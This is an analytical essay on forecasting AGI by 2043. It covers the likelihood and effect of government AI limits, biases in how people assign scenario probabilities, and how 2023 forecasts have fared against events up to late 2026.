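| The US, UK or EU restricts the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds | 25% by 2028, 50% by 2030, 75% by 2034 | Median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, 2026 |
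| The US and China sign a treaty that controls or monitors AI development | 19% by 2030, 30% by 2035, 40% by 2040 | Metaculus, 2025 |
| Major powers adopt an enforced moratorium on frontier AGI development | 23% by the end of 2033 | Manifold, 2026 |

The first row describes a modest step. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, panelists who expected an early restriction thought AI was already dangerous enough to prompt one, and pointed to Anthropic's decision to withhold its Mythos model. Those who expected a late one argued that such voluntary restraint makes government action less necessary, and that governments usually regulate how people use a product rather than whether companies may release it.

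The second figure comes from Metaculus' *Will the US and China be party to any AI regulation treaty* (2024). A treaty that only monitors AI development would count, but it might not slow it.

Manifold's *Will there be an international moratorium on frontier AGI development* requires much more. The moratorium must be binding, cover systems at or near the frontier, and include real enforcement such as inspections or chip controls. Either the United States, China, the EU and the UK must all join, or a smaller coalition must commit to enforcing the moratorium against everyone else. Manifold's 23% looks too high beside the Metaculus figures, which imply about a 28% chance of any US–China treaty by 2034, including weak ones. Manifold uses play money, and this market had very little trading.

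Forecasters were more sceptical at a two-day workshop held in 2023 by Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute, which had called for a six-month pause in AI development. They gave a 15% chance that the United States would restrict compute by 2027 and a 16% chance that it would sign a treaty with China by 2030 requiring both to be open about large training runs (Aldred, 2023). They gave only a 7% chance of a rule by 2028 requiring chips to track their own use. About 20 people took part, and only five or six answered each question.

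They put the chance of US compute restrictions by 2025 at 10% without a moderate AI catastrophe and 30% with one. The bar for "moderate" was low, since a catastrophe qualified if it led a head of state or senior minister of a major power to express concern in public.

### How much would the policies slow AI down?

The same workshop is a rare case of forecasters estimating AI progress with and without a policy. The participants gave a 90% chance that AI agents, programs that use a language model to carry out tasks, would improve themselves by rewriting the software around the model. They put the chance at 67% if the government restricted how programs could call on language models, and at 60% if it also banned the open release of powerful models.

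The first policy therefore makes self-improvement about 26% less likely, and the two together make it a third less likely. But the participants saw only a 7% chance that the government would adopt the first by 2027. Putting both figures into the law of total probability gives

(0.07 × 67%) + (0.93 × 90%) = 88.4%.

The chance that the policy is adopted lowers the forecast by less than two points. These numbers are more useful for showing how to ask the question than for answering it, because they come from a small group and concern a limited kind of self-improvement that is far from AGI.

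Such conditional forecasts can mislead, because governments are more likely to restrict AI when it is advancing quickly. AGI may therefore be more common in futures with restrictions, even if the restrictions slow its development.

If governments are more likely to impose limits when progress is fast, limits can appear to speed up AGI even when they slow it down. Suppose there is a 30% chance of fast progress and a 70% chance of slow progress, and that without limits, AGI by 2043 is 90% likely if progress is fast and 10% likely if it is slow. Governments impose limits in 40% of the fast futures and 5% of the slow ones, and the limits always reduce the chance of AGI by a third. AGI by 2043 is then 48% likely in futures with limits and 27% likely in futures without them.

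The example supports Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's decision to raise their estimate of the chance of regulation in a world on course for AGI. The chance of limits is 15.5% overall, but 33% among futures that would otherwise have AGI by 2043. The discount rule should use the 33% figure, which correctly lowers the forecast from 34% to 30.3%. Using 15.5% would lower it only to 32.2%.

### Does rivalry rule out restraint?

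Many people think competition between the United States and China makes a binding limit very unlikely. Each government expects AI to bring economic and military advantages, and each can reasonably fear that the other will cheat. American firms lead by only seven months, so they would soon lose first place if they stopped alone. The 2023 workshop gave an 8.5% chance that the American president would publicly oppose racing by 2025, and 5% for the Chinese president. Governments may also be too slow. Brandt and Segal surveyed 350 foreign policy experts for the Council on Foreign Relations, and almost all agreed that governments were failing to keep pace with AI.

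Supporters of a treaty reply that governments do not need to trust each other if they can verify compliance. *AI 2040: Plan A* estimates that about 99% of AI-relevant compute is in large data centres that governments could declare and inspect. The first monitoring hardware would cost less than $10 billion and add 0.1% to 1% to the cost of each new data centre. Each country would regulate its own companies and could verify what the others were doing. *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence* (Scher, 2025) bases its argument partly on past arms control agreements, which countries signed and kept while remaining rivals.

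The remaining 1% is a bigger problem for a long pause than for a short one. If algorithms kept improving 3.5-fold a year, as Whitfill and colleagues estimated, then in under four years a secret project with 1% of the world's compute could do what would have required all of it when the pause began. Algorithms would probably improve more slowly during a pause, but a treaty that bans large training runs and allows research would still become less effective every year.

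This is why some proposals go further. Scher would have an international body restrict research as well as ban large training runs, though he acknowledges how hard it is to tell dangerous AI work from harmless work. Plan A avoids part of the problem by letting declared projects continue slowly, so that a secret project has to compete with projects that are still advancing.

Restrictions might also make monitoring harder by creating more companies to watch. Workshop participants gave a 51% chance that more than ten developers would be at the frontier in 2030, and a 68% chance if governments limited compute, because the leaders could no longer pull ahead by buying more of it. In a Council on Foreign Relations survey, however, 43% of foreign policy experts thought a binding treaty would concentrate AI capabilities in fewer hands, which would give countries without those capabilities a reason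 to stay out of the treaty.

Rivalry is a strong reason to doubt an early treaty, but it makes some other restraints, such as export controls, more likely. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders point out that the supply chain for AI is global, so a country that sees a rival pulling ahead may try to cut off the rival's materials or machines. A pause also benefits the country that is behind, which could make China more willing to sign a treaty than many Americans expect.

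### A worked estimate

The chance that a binding limit keeps AGI from arriving by 2043 is

P(adopted) × P(binds the leading developers) × P(delay passes 2043).

Each probability assumes that the earlier conditions are met, and the last applies to futures that would otherwise have had AGI by the deadline. The estimate is calculated as if the starting forecasts assumed no such limit, which probably overstates the limit's effect.

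| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Major powers adopt a binding limit on frontier development by January 2033 | 15% | Assumption, within the 5% to 20% for Plan A and below Manifold's 23% |
| The limit binds the leading American and Chinese developers before they reach AGI | 60% | Assumption |
| Length of the delay | 10 years | Plan A's decade of slower development |
| Delay passes 2043, using the expert panel's dates | 64% | Calculated with the delay rule |
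| Delay passes 2043, using the essay's prior | 46% | Calculated with the delay rule |
| Delay passes 2043, using the Metaculus dates | 30% | Calculated with the delay rule |

The result for the expert panel is 0.15 × 0.60 × 0.64, or 5.8%, which lowers its forecast from 25.5% to 24.0%. The essay's prior falls from 24.8% to 23.8%. The Metaculus forecast falls from 88% to 85.6%, a smaller proportional drop, because its forecasters expect AGI so early that a limit would often come too late.

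Making the limit permanent would not change these results much, because a ten-year delay starting in January 2033 already pushes all later arrivals past the deadline. Starting earlier matters more. On the experts' dates, a permanent ban that held everywhere from January 2029 would make AGI by 2043 about 88% less likely.

The 5.8% is far below Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's 30%. Reaching 30% with the experts' dates and a ten-year delay would require a 47% chance that governments adopt a limit that binds the leading developers. With the Metaculus dates, adoption would have to be almost certain. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's 30% makes more sense because they expected AGI to arrive late, so even a weak rule could delay it past 2043.

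Both assumptions in the table could be wrong by a factor of two. If governments are twice as likely to act in futures on course for AGI, as the earlier example suggests they might be, the experts' forecast falls to 22.6%. If half the limits apply only to systems beyond AGI, as Plan A's pause might, the original reduction shrinks from 1.5 percentage points to about 0.7.

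## How well can people judge the probabilities and weights?

The estimate for government limits depends on two assumed probabilities, and no record of similar cases supports either. Many professional scenario planners would refuse to give such numbers, and experiments show that the way a list of possibilities is written can greatly change the probabilities people assign.

### Should scenarios have probabilities at all?

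The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) gives British policymakers five scenarios, from "Slow Burn", where progress slows, to "Take-Off", where AI outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive tasks by 2030. The office deliberately gave no likelihoods. It argues that under deep uncertainty people do not even know the range of possible outcomes, and that calculating probabilities cannot solve this. Departments are supposed to check how a policy would perform in each scenario and revise it where it fails.

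*Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025), written for the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, presents five scenarios with two endings each. The think tank considered assigning likelihoods but decided against it, because it wanted policymakers to think through each possibility instead of asking which was most probable.

The law of total probability needs scenarios that exclude one another and cover every possibility, so forecasters could not assign probabilities to either set without redesigning it. The British scenarios overlap, and the real future may combine several of them, so their probabilities would not have to add up to 100%. The think tank started with the 512 possible combinations of answers to nine yes-or-no questions and discarded those it found inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant. It left out the combination of powerful open-weight models and no large-scale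 misuse, "not because it is unlikely" but because misuse matters more to policy.

Climate scientists have also argued about whether to assign probabilities to scenarios. In 2000 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) published 40 scenarios for greenhouse gas emissions without saying how likely any of them was. Stephen Schneider objected in *Nature* the next year that planners need to know how likely severe warming is, and that without guidance they would make up their own probabilities. Arnulf Grübler and Nebojsa Nakicenovic, who had worked on the scenarios, replied that emissions depend on choices people have yet to make, so nobody can estimate the probability of a scenario as they would for a natural process.

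Schneider's worry proved justified. In 2020 Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters complained, also in *Nature*, that many studies had presented a very high emissions scenario as "business as usual" although it was becoming less plausible. Readers can easily make the same mistake with AI scenarios. Anyone who treats the five British futures as equally likely will infer a 20% chance of take-off by 2030, which nobody estimated.

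The point about human choice is a good one, but forecasters can still give probabilities. A government can't sensibly treat its own next decision as a matter of chance, which is one reason the British scenarios assume no action by the British government. Forecasters can make the same assumption and give probabilities for everything else. An outsider can also forecast what a government will do, as people do before every election.

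A department can therefore stress-test a policy without probabilities, but anyone who wants to know the chance of AGI by 2043 needs them, and has to ask how well people are likely to judge them.

### Out of sight, out of mind

*Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) describes an experiment on fault trees that the same three researchers published in 1978. Engineers use these diagrams to sort everything that could go wrong with a system into branches. The tree in the experiment showed why a car might fail to start. One group of students saw six named causes and a seventh branch for all other problems. Two more groups saw trees with three of the named causes missing. Everyone estimated how many of every 100 starting failures each branch caused, and the instructions warned that the named causes probably did not cover everything.

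| Cause | Full tree (93 students) | Starter, ignition and mischief missing (29) | Battery, fuel and engine missing (26) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battery | 26.4% | 43.2% | – |
| Starting system | 19.5% | – | 35.7% |
| Fuel system | 19.3% | 30.9% | – |
| Ignition system | 14.4% | – | 34.3% |
| Engine | 7.6% | 11.6% | – |
| Mischief | 5.1% | – | 7.3% |
| All other problems | 7.8% | 14.0% | 22.7% |
| "All other", if it had absorbed the missing causes | 7.8% | 46.8% | 61.1% |

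The students gave most of the missing causes' share to the causes they could still see. Professional mechanics with about 15 years of experience did little better. The 16 who saw a shortened tree put 21.5% on "all other problems", but the answers of 13 colleagues who saw the full tree implied that the figure should have been 44.1%.

Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three explanations: people might fail to think of the missing causes, be unsure which branch a cause belongs to, or trust that whoever drew the tree included everything important. They concluded that failing to think of causes was a broad threat to estimates of this kind, and that confusion about the branches sometimes made the problem worse.

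The 2023 essay has no entry for "all other scenarios", so anything the essayist left out, such as a ban on AI development, has no effect on the scenario result. The mechanics' answers suggest that even if the essayist had added this entry, they would have given it too low a probability.

In a second study, people who saw a shortened tree thought the car was less likely to fail at all. People also judged a cause to be more important when the researchers split it into two branches, according to Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein's *Fault Trees* (2012), a reprint of the original paper. The essay lists the digital and physical sides of cooking separately, which could have made cooking seem more important to the essayist, in addition to affecting the formula.

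### Naming a possibility makes it seem likelier

Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler's *Support Theory* (1994) proposes that people judge the probability of descriptions of events rather than of the events themselves. A description that names particular possibilities usually seems likelier than one that includes the same possibilities without naming them. In one experiment, people put the chance that a death in the United States was due to natural causes at 58%. Others gave 18% for cancer, 22% for heart attack and 33% for other natural causes, a total of 73%. Psychologists call splitting a broad category in this way "unpacking".

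To test whether people take the mention of cancer as a hint that it is common, the researchers asked people to take the last digit of their phone number and estimate what percentage of couples have that many children. The percentages still added up to more than 100%, even though a phone number gives no hint about how common a family size is.

Experts make the same error in their own field. Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995), in *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, gave 59 hospital doctors at Stanford the case of a young woman with abdominal pain. Half of them estimated the probabilities of two diagnoses and "none of the above", and gave "none of the above" 50%. The others were given a list with three more diagnoses, including appendicitis. Those three and "none of the above" should also have totalled 50%, but they totalled 69%. The estimate for gastroenteritis, which was on both lists,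 was 31% on the short list and 16% on the long one.

They then described a heart attack patient to 52 doctors in Tel Aviv and asked each to estimate the probability of only one of four outcomes. The average answers were 14% for dying in hospital, 26% for dying within a year of leaving, 55% for living between one and ten years, and 69% for living more than ten years. These add up to 164%. But when medical students considered only whether the patient would survive the hospital stay, half put the chance of survival at 78% and the other half put the chance of death at 21%, for a total of 99%.

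A survey can divide up the possible dates for AGI in the same way. If it asks some people about AGI before 2030, others about the 2030s and others about the 2040s, the probabilities they give will probably add up to too much. Asking whether AGI will arrive by 2043 is less likely to inflate the estimate.

Imagining scenarios in detail can lead political experts to give probabilities that add up to more than 100%. The psychologist Philip Tetlock, who later ran the tournaments that identified superforecasters, asked specialists to imagine detailed ways in which Canada might break up, such as Quebec seceding and other provinces following, or in which Japan's economy might develop. Before the exercise, their probabilities added up to roughly 100%. Afterwards, the average total for Canada was 158%, according to *Mind Wide Open*, a blog account of the work. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005),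 Tetlock reports that open-minded experts, who were usually the better forecasters, were more susceptible to this error.

Dividing each of these answers by 1.58 makes them add up to 100%, so a 40% becomes about 25%. This assumes that imagining the possibilities inflated every probability by the same proportion, which is unlikely if some stories were more vivid than others.

Most of these experiments show that people contradict themselves, without showing which answer is right. A longer list may remind people of real possibilities or merely make remote ones vivid. The heart attack case is more informative because the doctors' estimates could be compared with published survival figures, and all four groups had overestimated the probability of the outcome they were asked to judge.

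### How a list tilts the forecast

Under the discount rule, listing risks separately lowers the forecast. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's five separate risks imply a 62% chance of derailment. The Stanford doctors' total rose by a factor of 1.38 when the list became longer. If listing five risks had the same effect here, a single broad question about derailment would have produced an estimate of 45%. That estimate would reduce a 24.8% prior that ignores these risks to 13.6%, while the 62% estimate reduces it to 9.4%. The factor comes from a medical case, so this calculation shows only how large the effect could be.

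An optimist can also skew the result upward. The critic who added three rescue events to the chain, each with a 5% probability, raised the forecast about 35-fold.

The tailwinds in the essay outweigh the headwinds, so if naming the scenarios inflated all 28 probabilities by a factor of 1.38, the reconstructed result would rise from 7.5% to 10.4%, ignoring the 100% limit on each probability. The same tendency can therefore raise or lower a forecast, depending on what is listed.

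Listing equal numbers of headwinds and tailwinds would not solve this, because there may really be more of one than the other. Redelmeier and colleagues advise doctors to compare possibilities at similar levels of detail. The essay instead judges three kinds of kitchen work one by one but puts the industrial future of every poor country into a single scenario. A forecaster could also ask a sceptic and an optimist to write separate lists before anyone assigns probabilities.

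People are also too sure of their numbers. Slovic and colleagues report that when researchers ask people for a range that should contain the true value 98% of the time, the range misses it 20% to 50% of the time. Seven internationally known engineers once predicted how high an embankment could be before its clay foundation gave way. Each gave a range meant to have a 50% chance of containing the answer, and none of the ranges did. The essay's random draws keep its 5% for AI as a public good between 2.5% and 10%, which looks narrow for events this unfamiliar.

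### Does breaking a question into parts help?

The usual argument for dividing up a hard question is that people know more about its parts than about the whole. Most people couldn't say how many piano tuners work in Chicago, but they can guess the population, the share of homes with a piano and how many pianos one tuner can service.

Donald MacGregor and Scott Armstrong tested whether dividing a question into parts improves people's estimates in *Judgmental Decomposition* (1994). In two earlier studies, multiplying estimates of the parts had improved accuracy on nine problems where the answer was a very large number and people were highly uncertain about it. It had not helped on six problems that were more ordinary. They found the same pattern in new experiments with 280 people, and dividing the ordinary problems often made the answers worse.

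Suppose a forecast multiplies five estimates, each typically too high or too low by a factor of two. Some of the errors cancel, so the product is typically wrong by a factor of about 4.7 (two to the power of √5). That is much better than a direct guess that misses by a factor of 100, but worse than one that misses by a factor of three. If all five errors go the same way, the product is wrong by a factor of 32.

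The evidence that dividing a question into parts helps is weaker for probabilities than for quantities. Henrion, Fischer and Mullin (1993), in *Divide and Conquer?*, asked people for probability distributions over unknown quantities, either directly or by estimating the parts. Dividing the question didn't make the estimates more accurate or help people judge how uncertain they were. Hora, Dodd and Hora (1993) found that it did help people judge their uncertainty, so the question isn't settled.

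Most forecasters' direct guesses for the probability of AGI by 2043 lie between 10% and 90%, so splitting the question into parts can't remove an error of several orders of magnitude unless the true probability is close to zero, as Allyn-Feuer and Sanders believe. The parts are not much more familiar than the whole. Someone unsure about AGI is probably just as unsure whether firms will build cheap robots once the algorithms exist. Splitting the question also risks the multiple-stage fallacy.

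Dividing the question into parts helps most when there is separate data on one of the parts, such as how often recessions occur or how slower compute growth affects AI capability. It also lets critics see which part to dispute, even if the final estimate is no more accurate.

### When simple sums beat experts

*The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), by the psychologist Robyn Dawes, is the best defence of a weighted sum. In one example, 80 judges predicted the first-year grades of 90 graduate students at the University of Illinois from ten pieces of information, including test scores and earlier grades. Their predictions had an average correlation of 0.33 with the real grades, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Putting the ten items on a common scale and adding them with equal weights gave a correlation of 0.60. Even random weights gave 0.51,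 provided each item counted in the right direction.

Dawes concluded that people are good at choosing which factors to consider and judging whether each one raises or lowers the prediction, but bad at combining them in their heads. This seems to support the essayist, who chose the scenarios and their signs and used a formula to combine them. It also suggests that the exact weights hardly matter.

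The weights matter a good deal here. Giving all 28 scenarios the same weight in the reconstructed formula raises the result from 7.5% to 11.1%. Equal weights worked for Dawes because he measured how well a score ranked many students. A change of formula that adds ten points to every student's score, or doubles every score, leaves the ranking and the correlation the same.

The formula's sensitivity to wording also matters less in a ranking than in a forecast of one event. If someone used the formula to rank 50 countries by how soon they would automate, recasting outsourcing as a tailwind would add the same 9.3 points to every country's score and leave the ranking unchanged. In a forecast of one event, the same change would raise the forecast by 9.3 points.

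A university can turn a student's score into a probability of passing by looking up what share of past students with that score passed, but forecasters have no comparable set of past cases for AGI. Dawes's method also requires knowing whether each factor makes AGI by the deadline more or less likely, which is unclear for a war over Taiwan or for mass unemployment.

### Shocks that a single story leaves out

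Some forecasts tell one detailed story instead of listing scenarios. The AI Futures Project wrote *AI 2027*, published in 2025, by repeatedly asking what would most plausibly happen next. One critic, who admired the result, pointed out that this method produces an unrealistically smooth future. Some disruption, such as a war, a trade dispute or a scandal at a leading company, will happen over any few years, but no particular one is likely enough to be included in the story.

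Suppose there is a 20% chance of no serious obstacle, and eight different obstacles have a 10% chance each, with at most one occurring. A story with no serious obstacle is then the most likely of the nine, but it still has an 80% chance of being wrong. Forecasters who write such a story can therefore expect AGI to arrive later than it does in the story, as several of the people behind *AI 2027* did.

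The critic also argued that shocks can slow AI much more than they can speed it up. If AGI is four years away, a breakthrough can bring it forward by at most four years, while a collapse of the chip supply or a strict ban could delay it by ten years or more. This argument is convincing for people who expect AGI soon.

Some shocks could speed AI up, and others could speed it up in some ways while slowing it in others. The Centre for Future Generations notes that a Chinese move against Taiwan would slow the growth of compute but make an AI arms race more likely. In one of its scenarios, an invasion slows the growth of training compute. In another, a wave of AI-driven cyberattacks pushes that growth above its trend in 2029, as developers hurry to build models for defence.

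The effect of accelerations and delays on the chance of AGI by 2043 depends on how the predicted arrival dates are distributed. With the Forecasting Research Institute's expert dates, a three-year acceleration raises the chance by about as much as a three-year delay lowers it. With the Metaculus dates, the acceleration adds only about 3.5 percentage points, less than the delay subtracts, because most of the probability already falls before the 2043 cutoff. Leaving out these shocks therefore makes the estimated chance too high when the predicted dates are early, but doesn't necessarily distort it when they are late, unless delays are also more common or longer than accelerations.

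### Better ways to ask

A little training can reduce some of these errors. In forecasting tournaments sponsored by American intelligence agencies, organisers gave some participants less than an hour of training a year. *Better forecasting* describes two versions of the training. One covered probabilistic reasoning. The other covered developing scenarios, including best and worst cases, and taught people to make the probabilities of all the options add up to 100%. Chang and colleagues (2016) found that training improved accuracy scores by 6% to 11%. The tournament questions were about events that would be settled within months, so the gain may not carry over to forecasts for 2043.

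The Forecasting Research Institute has developed a more ambitious method called conditional trees. An interviewer starts with a question about the distant future and asks an expert which nearer event would most change their answer. The expert estimates the probability of that event, then answers the original question twice, once assuming the event happens and once assuming it doesn't. The interviewer can then follow either branch and ask which later event would matter most there.

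A person's probability estimates have to be consistent with each other. If someone gives an event a 50% chance, and thinks AGI by 2043 is 30% likely if the event happens and 20% likely if it doesn't, their overall probability of AGI by 2043 has to be 25%. If they had directly estimated 40%, they must change at least one of the numbers. The essay's weights cannot be checked this way.

The method also helps forecasters decide which scenarios deserve attention. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI by 2043 a 24.8% chance and thinks some event is as likely as not. If the forecast would rise to 34.8% if the event happened and fall to 14.8% if it didn't, learning the outcome moves it by ten points either way. An event with a 5% chance that would halve the probability of AGI moves the forecast by only 1.2 points on average, because the event probably won't happen and the forecast would then barely change.

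In *Conditional Trees* (2024), the institute tested the method on whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100. Interviews with 21 AI experts and three superforecasters produced 75 questions. Eight superforecasters then estimated how the answers would change their view of the extinction risk. Among questions due to be settled by 2030, those from the trees were on average nine times as informative as the most popular AI questions on two forecasting platforms.

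The panel had only eight people, and popular questions are an easy standard to beat because users often choose them because they're interesting rather than because they bear on extinction. The test also measured how much forecasters expected to change their minds, so it doesn't show whether the trees make their probabilities more accurate.

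## How have the 2023 estimates fared?

Most of the essay's 28 scenarios run until 2043, so nobody can score them all yet. But some have already happened, and others have developed enough to show whether the essayist asked about the right things. The table applies the essay's own criteria, where it gives any, to events up to December 2026.

| Scenario | 2023 probability | Status | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
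| Routine contracts | 95% | Happened | Language models draft the common types |
| Digital side of cooking | 95% | Happened | Models find recipes, invent new ones and suggest substitutes |
| Digital healthcare | 67% | Under way | AI can diagnose and do paperwork, but doctors still run the process |
| Physical side of cooking | 58.3% | Under way | Machines do simple jobs, while delicate work lags |
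| Forming and running a business | 10.5% | Under way | Companies have run small trials |
| A new form of AI as important as reinforcement learning | 75% | Too vague to judge | The essay gives no test of what counts as new |
| Basic AI research spreads to more kinds of project | 80% | Under way | AI has many new uses, mostly through general models |
| Developers improve existing AI instead of building new kinds | 65% | Happened | Most investment has gone into language models |
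| Developers build twenty new narrow AIs and combine the ones that matter | 16.8% | Not yet | Developers took a different route |
| Severe recession or long-lasting slow growth | 36% | Not yet | The stagnation part is too vague to judge |
| Taxes on AI profits, or limits on selling AI products | 60% | Taxes not yet, limits under way | A few bans cover particular products |
| Legal action over AI ownership or monopolies | 40% | Happened | Courts have heard many ownership cases |
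| AI causes lasting unemployment, and firms invest the savings | 30% | Not yet | Unemployment is low |
| Work keeps moving to cheaper labour abroad | 88% | Under way | Only a reversal could settle it before 2043 |

Contracts and recipes were the easiest to predict, because language models could nearly do both in 2023. The essay's 67% for healthcare is an average of 85% for recommending standard care, 35% for diagnosis and treatment based on a patient's information, and 80% for administration. Diagnosis, which the essay rated least likely, has advanced quickly. In *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, Nori and colleagues (2025) tested a Microsoft system on 304 difficult cases from a medical journal. It diagnosed about 85% of them correctly, while 21 doctors working without books or colleagues averaged 20%. The essay also predicted that doctors and other interests would resist such systems,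 which a test on published cases can't measure.

For cooking, the American chain Sweetgreen opened a restaurant in 2023 where a machine dispenses the ingredients. That is one of the jobs to which the essay gave 65%. For business, Anthropic let a model run a small shop in its office in 2025, and the shop lost money. A later trial with newer models did better, though people could still talk the AI into bad deals. The essay required an AI that could negotiate and cope with competitors whose actions it can't see, so an office shop is an easy version of the test.

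Since late 2024, developers have used reinforcement learning to train language models to reason in writing before they answer. The essay treats language models and reinforcement learning as separate kinds of AI, so readers could disagree about whether the combination is different enough to count as a new form of AI.

The economic and legal scenarios have mostly moved slowly. The American economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026, according to the government's revised estimate of November 25 (Axios, *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*, 2026). Unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026 (HRD America, *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs*, 2026). The tax scenario, which the essay gave a 60% chance, requires taxes in most of the G7 and developed Asian countries, and that has not happened. But the scenario's title also mentions restrictions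 on sales. An EU ban on apps that make fake nude images began to apply in December 2026, and three of the seven G7 countries are EU members. In the courts, Anthropic settled claims over pirated books for $1.5 billion (The Rio Times, *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training*, 2026). It isn't clear whether the essayist would count a dispute over training data as one about "ownership".

### A headwind that helped

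The essayist expected AGI to need many narrow systems, one for each kind of work, and so listed a shortage of new AI projects as an obstacle. Developers did concentrate on language models, as the essayist predicted, but those models turned out to be useful for programming, mathematics, medicine and law. The concentration therefore probably helped progress toward AGI instead of slowing it.

Contracts, digital cooking, legal action and the focus on existing AI have all happened. If we set their probabilities to 100% in the reconstructed formula, the estimated chance of AGI by 2043 falls from 7.5% to 5.4%. If we generously count digital healthcare and wider AI research as complete too, it recovers to 7.4%. After three and a half years of very fast AI progress, the essay's method would therefore give AGI by 2043 about the same chance as before, or a lower one.

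### The technical assumptions behind 0.4%

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders made more precise claims, so it is easier to see where events have departed from them.

| Step by 2043 | 2023 probability | Status | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithms for AGI | 60% | Under way | Public models succeed half the time at software tasks of up to 27 hours |
| Learning faster than people do | 40% | Under way for computer work | Models practise many simulated tasks in parallel |
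| Running cost below $25 an hour | 16% | Under way | Far cheaper for some expert work, unknown for AGI |
| Cheap, capable robots | 60% | Not yet | Nobody builds anything close to the 40 million a year in the paper's example |
| Massive production of chips and power | 46% | Under way | Spending is far ahead of the paper's projection |

In 2023, matching the forecasters' estimate of the brain's computation with Nvidia's H100 chips would have cost between $250,000 and $2.5 million an hour, at $2.50 per chip per hour. Better hardware alone could not lower that cost enough, so the forecasters were almost certain that if cheap AGI arrived by 2043, it would be because AGI needs much less computation than a brain.

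Some expert work already needs much less. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra et al., 2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 50 unpublished research calculations in theoretical physics. A typical one would take a world expert about a day or less. The model got 49 final answers right at an average cost of under $3.

At the 2023 price, $3 buys 1.2 hours on one H100, or about 4 × 10¹⁸ calculations. If the expert would have needed eight hours, the model did the equivalent of 1.5 × 10¹⁴ calculations a second, about 1/670,000 of the lower brain estimate. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders gave only a 10% chance that AGI would need 1/100,000 of a brain or less. This comparison is rough because newer chips do more per dollar and OpenAI's prices may not match its costs. More importantly, well-defined calculations are a small part of human work, and a model that could do all of it might need far more computation.

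The trend in prices has the same limitation, because researchers can measure it only for work that AI can already do. Epoch AI's *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. At that rate, the 100,000-fold reduction the two forecasters thought AGI required would take four and a half years.

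### Nvidia's revenue

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimated how many chips the industry could make by projecting Nvidia's data-centre revenue, which stood at roughly $4 billion a quarter and had grown about 50% a year. If that growth continued, a scenario they called aggressive, revenue would reach $36 trillion a year in 2042. Making the chips would require about 50 million wafers a year, 25 times the world's production of the most advanced wafers when they wrote.

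The paper's projection of 50% annual growth in Nvidia's data-centre revenue has been too slow so far. At that rate, revenue would have reached about $18 billion a quarter by autumn 2026. Nvidia reported total revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter, about 93% of it from data centres, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026). Data-centre revenue was therefore about $108 billion, six times the projection. At the projected rate, it would not have reached that level until 2031.

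Revenue overstates the growth in chips, because Nvidia now earns more from each wafer and also sells networking equipment. Even if revenue per wafer had stayed the same, the surge would not change the forecast much. If we assume the industry is now certain to meet the three lowest of the paper's seven levels of need, the probability of the production step rises only from 46% to 48%. If we also raise the chance of meeting the fourth, ten million wafers, from 34% to 90%, it reaches 56%. Most of the remaining doubt comes from the possibility that AGI will need hundreds of millions of wafers or more, which we can't judge from Nvidia's sales.

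### Driving, and AI that speeds up AI

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders cited AI's failure to solve walking, simulating a worm's nervous system, driving and radiology as evidence that current algorithms were missing something. Driving now looks different. Waymo's cars give over half a million rides a week, Fortune reports in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026), and the company's own analysis finds that they have 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. Waymo still had to pause its freeway rides in November after several cars drove into a construction closure, the kind of unusual situation the two forecasters thought would cause trouble.

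Their argument against self-accelerating progress has held up less well. They expected early AI to be too expensive and unreliable to speed up research much. In November 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as before, and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, add that METR would not be surprised by a speedup anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. The estimate covers one company, and faster software research doesn't build robots or power stations. But AI speeding up AI research is the kind of feedback they considered unlikely before AGI.

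Suppose we revise the chain to account for all this, using illustrative guesses of 80% for algorithms, 70% for learning, 50% for cost and 56% for production, and leave the other steps unchanged. The forecast rises ninefold, from 0.4% to 3.5%. Someone who accepts the chain would still think AGI by 2043 is unlikely, despite the evidence of AI progress. Whether all ten steps are necessary affects the forecast more than any of these revisions.

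Nothing has yet refuted the 0.4% estimate either. The paper lists achievements that would not count as AGI, including safe self-driving cars, fluent conversational AI, and AI that is as intelligent as people but costs too much to run. Its two forecasters expected "stunning advancements" within 20 years.

### What an early score can show

Events that resolve early are a biased sample of the list. A software advance can happen at any time, whereas "outsourcing continues" can't come true until 2043. A forecaster who gave 95% to every capability would look very accurate in the early years, because only the successes could be scored by then.

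The fact that an event hasn't happened yet is usually weak evidence about a long-range forecast of it. If a severe recession has a 20% chance of happening within 20 years, the chance of one in the first three and a half years is only about 4%. If the 20-year chance is 40%, the early chance is about 9%. Someone who thought the two estimates equally likely to be right should now, with no severe recession so far, give the lower one a 51% chance of being right.

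A scenario that comes true also doesn't confirm the weight it was given. Companies have sued each other over AI, but to test the weight of 0.1 we would need to know how quickly AI would have advanced without the lawsuits. The same applies to the 75% chance that a war would push AGI past 2043. Early scoring works best for measurable quantities such as costs, revenue and benchmark scores, which can be tested again each year.

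### How forecasters have done on AI

The best test of such estimates comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022 with superforecasters and experts on various risks. Sanders took part and won prize money. In a 2025 follow-up, the institute compared the forecasts with what had happened. The table shows the probability each group had given to AI doing as well as it did by mid-2025.

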